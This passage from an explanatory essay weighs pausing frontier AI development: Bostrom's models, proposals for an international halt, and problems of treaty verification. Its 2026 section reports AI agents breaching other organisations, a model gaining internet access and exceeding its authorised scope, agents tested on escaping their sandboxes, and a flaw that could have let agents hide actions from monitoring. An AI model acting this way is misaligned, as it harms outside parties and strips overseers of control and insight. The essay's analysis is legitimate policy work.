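Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability research immediately, since none could get ahead. Karnofsky advises keeping such research from careless developers. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gan's result requires complete and immediate publication and doesn't account for foreign rivals. Partial publication could help careless developers catch up without ending the race.

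### Three ways to hold, and how they can fail

Bostrom compares a hold by the leading developer, which would use up its lead, with a government moratorium and an international ban. He finds the leader's hold relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But a lead of a few months would cover only the very fast phase of safety progress in his model.

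A government can make a hold last longer and apply it to all the developers in its country, but foreign developers could continue. If the rule exempted national security, work might move from companies to the military, where there would be less public oversight and perhaps less skill in alignment. An international ban could prevent both, but only with strict enforcement. Otherwise, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Bostrom fears that strict enforcement might lead towards a global totalitarian system. A strictly enforced ban might also last forever, because AI development could not continue anywhere.

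Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Campaigners could turn violent, or AI companies could band together and push safety researchers aside. During a pause, paperwork could crowd out safety research, a recession could make countries more hostile to one another, and people would have to live longer with the dangers of existing AI without help from better systems. Bostrom gives no probabilities, so his list can't establish that a pause would do more harm than good. Secret projects, military development and international rivalry could also arise without a pause.

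Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour an international halt. The institute is a non-profit that considers extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they propose first building an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI work if governments decide to. This partly answers the objection that a pause might come too early, since governments can prepare one without starting it. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium if countries restrain one another by threatening sabotage, and high under either light regulation or a race led by the United States government.

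They admit that a halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay AI's benefits and might last for decades. They also rate the risk that a halt would lock in bad values or a lasting tyranny as medium, no better than under light regulation. Their case therefore depends on how likely a misaligned system is to cause extinction. Someone who puts launch risk at 5% has much less reason to accept a halt lasting decades.

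Supporters of limits have also tried to address the fear that a ban would be permanent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under most proposals the limits are meant to be temporary, and examines how an agreement could end them. In one design from earlier work, each country holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding that key. This would make cheating harder, but it might also let one country prolong the halt alone.

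The draft treaty discussed in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would limit research as well as chips. Limiting both would reduce the risk of a sudden jump in AI when a pause ended, but inspectors can count chips in a data centre far more easily than they can tell what a mathematician is working on.

Growing computing power also makes a pause harder to police. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which the United States and China halt development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. If each country's stock of chips doubles every year and a secret project uses a fixed share of one country's chips, a training run that would have taken two years at the start of the pause would take about three weeks by the end. Inspectors who could detect a violation in time in 2035 might be far too slow in 2040, so the agreement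 would have to limit the number of chips or make inspections faster every year.

### What developers and governments did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with the arithmetic showing that holding gains nothing when a careless rival is close behind. It also means the commitment no longer applies in a close race, when developers are most likely to weaken precautions.

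Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless held back some of their work that summer, after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

| Developer | What had happened | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
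| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | The three breaches | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, late September | A model in training had gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | At most 11 days |
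| OpenAI, reported 28 September | A model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

The companies made these decisions themselves. Most of the details come from their own statements, though the Wall Street Journal reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Accounts of the September pause differ. The Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites.

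The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during that pause OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. So OpenAI waited for specific repairs rather than for general progress in alignment research. All the holds on training were much shorter than the 3.6 months that Bostrom's model often recommends, and rivals continued to introduce models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later.

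In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a longer period, an extra year or two for safety work. That is about as long as Bostrom's very fast and fast phases combined. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally, but Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators.

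Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, also endorsed the essay. Their replies are some evidence against Karnofsky's view that rivals don't want to slow down, but agreeing is easy, and neither man promised to slow down unilaterally. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

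Governments did little to limit the speed of AI development. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord requires four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. On the same day, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

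In Gan's model, audits that made labs do more safety work would reduce the danger without slowing the race. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond by also moving more computing power into capability research.

The incidents behind these holds happened during testing or training, so they don't fit the simple timing models, in which all the danger from AI comes at launch. The incidents were security breaches, far short of a global catastrophe, but they show that a system can do harm outside the organization developing it before anyone decides to release it. Gan's model fits these events better because it separates the danger of running a system from the danger of training a stronger one.

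If running the system internally carried a 3% yearly risk of catastrophe, the 11-month hold in the rival example would shrink to seven months. But a developer can also reduce that risk without launching sooner, by containing the system better or switching it off. Containment depends on knowing what the system is doing, and The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Switching the system off is safer, but researchers can't study it while it's off. When OpenAI stopped evaluations as well as training in September, it gave up some of the testing that makes a hold worthwhile.
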